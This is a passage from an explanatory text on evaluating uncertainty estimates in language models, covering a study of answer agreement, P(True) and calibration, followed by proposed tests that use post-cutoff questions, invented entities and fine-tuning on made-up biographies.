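Müller and colleagues tested whether agreement between sampled answers still works as an uncertainty estimate when answers are long. They collected 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven datasets of science and mathematics questions, using 250 questions per dataset and ten samples per prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each of the four options in a separate prompt. The average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Every question had a known answer, which avoided most of the problem of judging correctness.

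Only agreement on the final answer tracked accuracy across models and datasets. Stated confidence was almost always high, and in the instruction-tuned models it had no visible relation to accuracy. P(True) was often close to 1 whatever the answer. A fourth method multiplied together the confidence values of all the tokens, which pushed its scores towards zero, since 1,000 tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.00004.

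A separate experiment suggests why P(True) failed. Müller and colleagues had the models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and compared the probability of that letter with accuracy. Most instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, so the probability was almost the same for easy and hard questions. Some reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, largely avoided this, but others did not.

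The good result for agreement seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that further training and step-by-step reasoning break calibration. The difference may lie partly in the measure, since Müller and colleagues summarise each method by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. If a model's answers are right 80%, 90% and 100% of the time when its agreement is 60%, 80% and 100%, the correlation is perfect, although the model is underconfident. But they also report that the calibration plots looked well aligned, so the measure can't be the whole explanation. The tasks differ too, and deciding whether one given option is right leaves less room for disagreement than producing a number.

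Müller and colleagues wrote that shared errors, ambiguous questions and faulty grouping would undermine agreement, but they found none of these to be systematic in their data. The result therefore applies to questions with one checkable answer.

### Questions that the model cannot know

Researchers can test epistemic uncertainty more directly by asking questions whose answers the model had no chance to learn, such as questions about events after its training data ends. Unlike a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, such a question has a right answer, which becomes known later. But a model can be right to be confident about some future events, such as an election in which one candidate leads by 30 points. The test also has the same weakness as the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, because a program that looks for a recent year in the question would pass it. Asking about the same yearly tournament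 before and after the training cutoff removes most other cues, but the year remains.

Refusals also cause a problem for semantic entropy, because five answers of "I don't know" have the same meaning and therefore an entropy of zero, the value for complete certainty. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this with GPT-4 and set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "not available".

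Questions about invented entities, such as a protein that doesn't exist, have almost the same weakness as out-of-distribution detection benchmarks. Such a protein has no correct function, just as a house number has no correct CIFAR-10 class, and an odd name may reveal that the protein is invented. Questions about real but obscure proteins make a better test because researchers can look up the answers.

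Ielanskyi and colleagues used two existing datasets as OOD text, one of questions with controversial or unknown answers and one of questions that can't be answered from the accompanying passage. High uncertainty is reasonable on both, but it needn't be epistemic, since a model may have learned a great deal about a controversy. They also shuffled the words of a passage and tested whether uncertainty rose with the amount of shuffling. Answer length performed very well on this test even though it doesn't estimate knowledge, so a shortcut can pass this test too.

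Testing on questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous is less vulnerable to the shortcut, because both kinds can come from the same source. This mainly tests the aleatoric estimate, which should be higher on the ambiguous questions. Ambiguity alone should not raise the epistemic estimate, but that estimate may rightly be higher if the model has also learned less about those questions, as happened with ambiguous images in CIFAR-10H.

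Fine-tuning a model on invented facts would give researchers the most control. They could write biographies of 1,000 made-up people, each born in one of ten equally common cities, and leave out the birthplace of 200 of them. Each biography would also report the result of a separate fair coin toss. After training the model on these texts, the researchers would know the correct uncertainty values for a new question.

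| Question | Correct total uncertainty | Correct epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace that the texts mention | 0 | 0 |
| Birthplace that the texts leave out | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Result of a person's next coin toss | 0.693 | 0 |

These values assume that the model has learned everything in the texts, which researchers can check by asking about the birthplaces that the texts mention. Semantic entropy could at best match the middle column, so this test would distinguish it from an epistemic estimate. The test would also check the size of the estimates, which AUROC does not measure.

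If a model were fine-tuned on invented biographies of the same style and length, some without a birthplace, neither the wording nor the name would reveal which birthplaces were missing. A score that measures only how familiar a name is would fail, because the model would have seen all the names equally often. This avoids the weakness of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test. However, the facts are artificial, and a model may store a few thousand sentences from fine-tuning differently from what it learned in pretraining, so a method that passes could still fail on ordinary questions.
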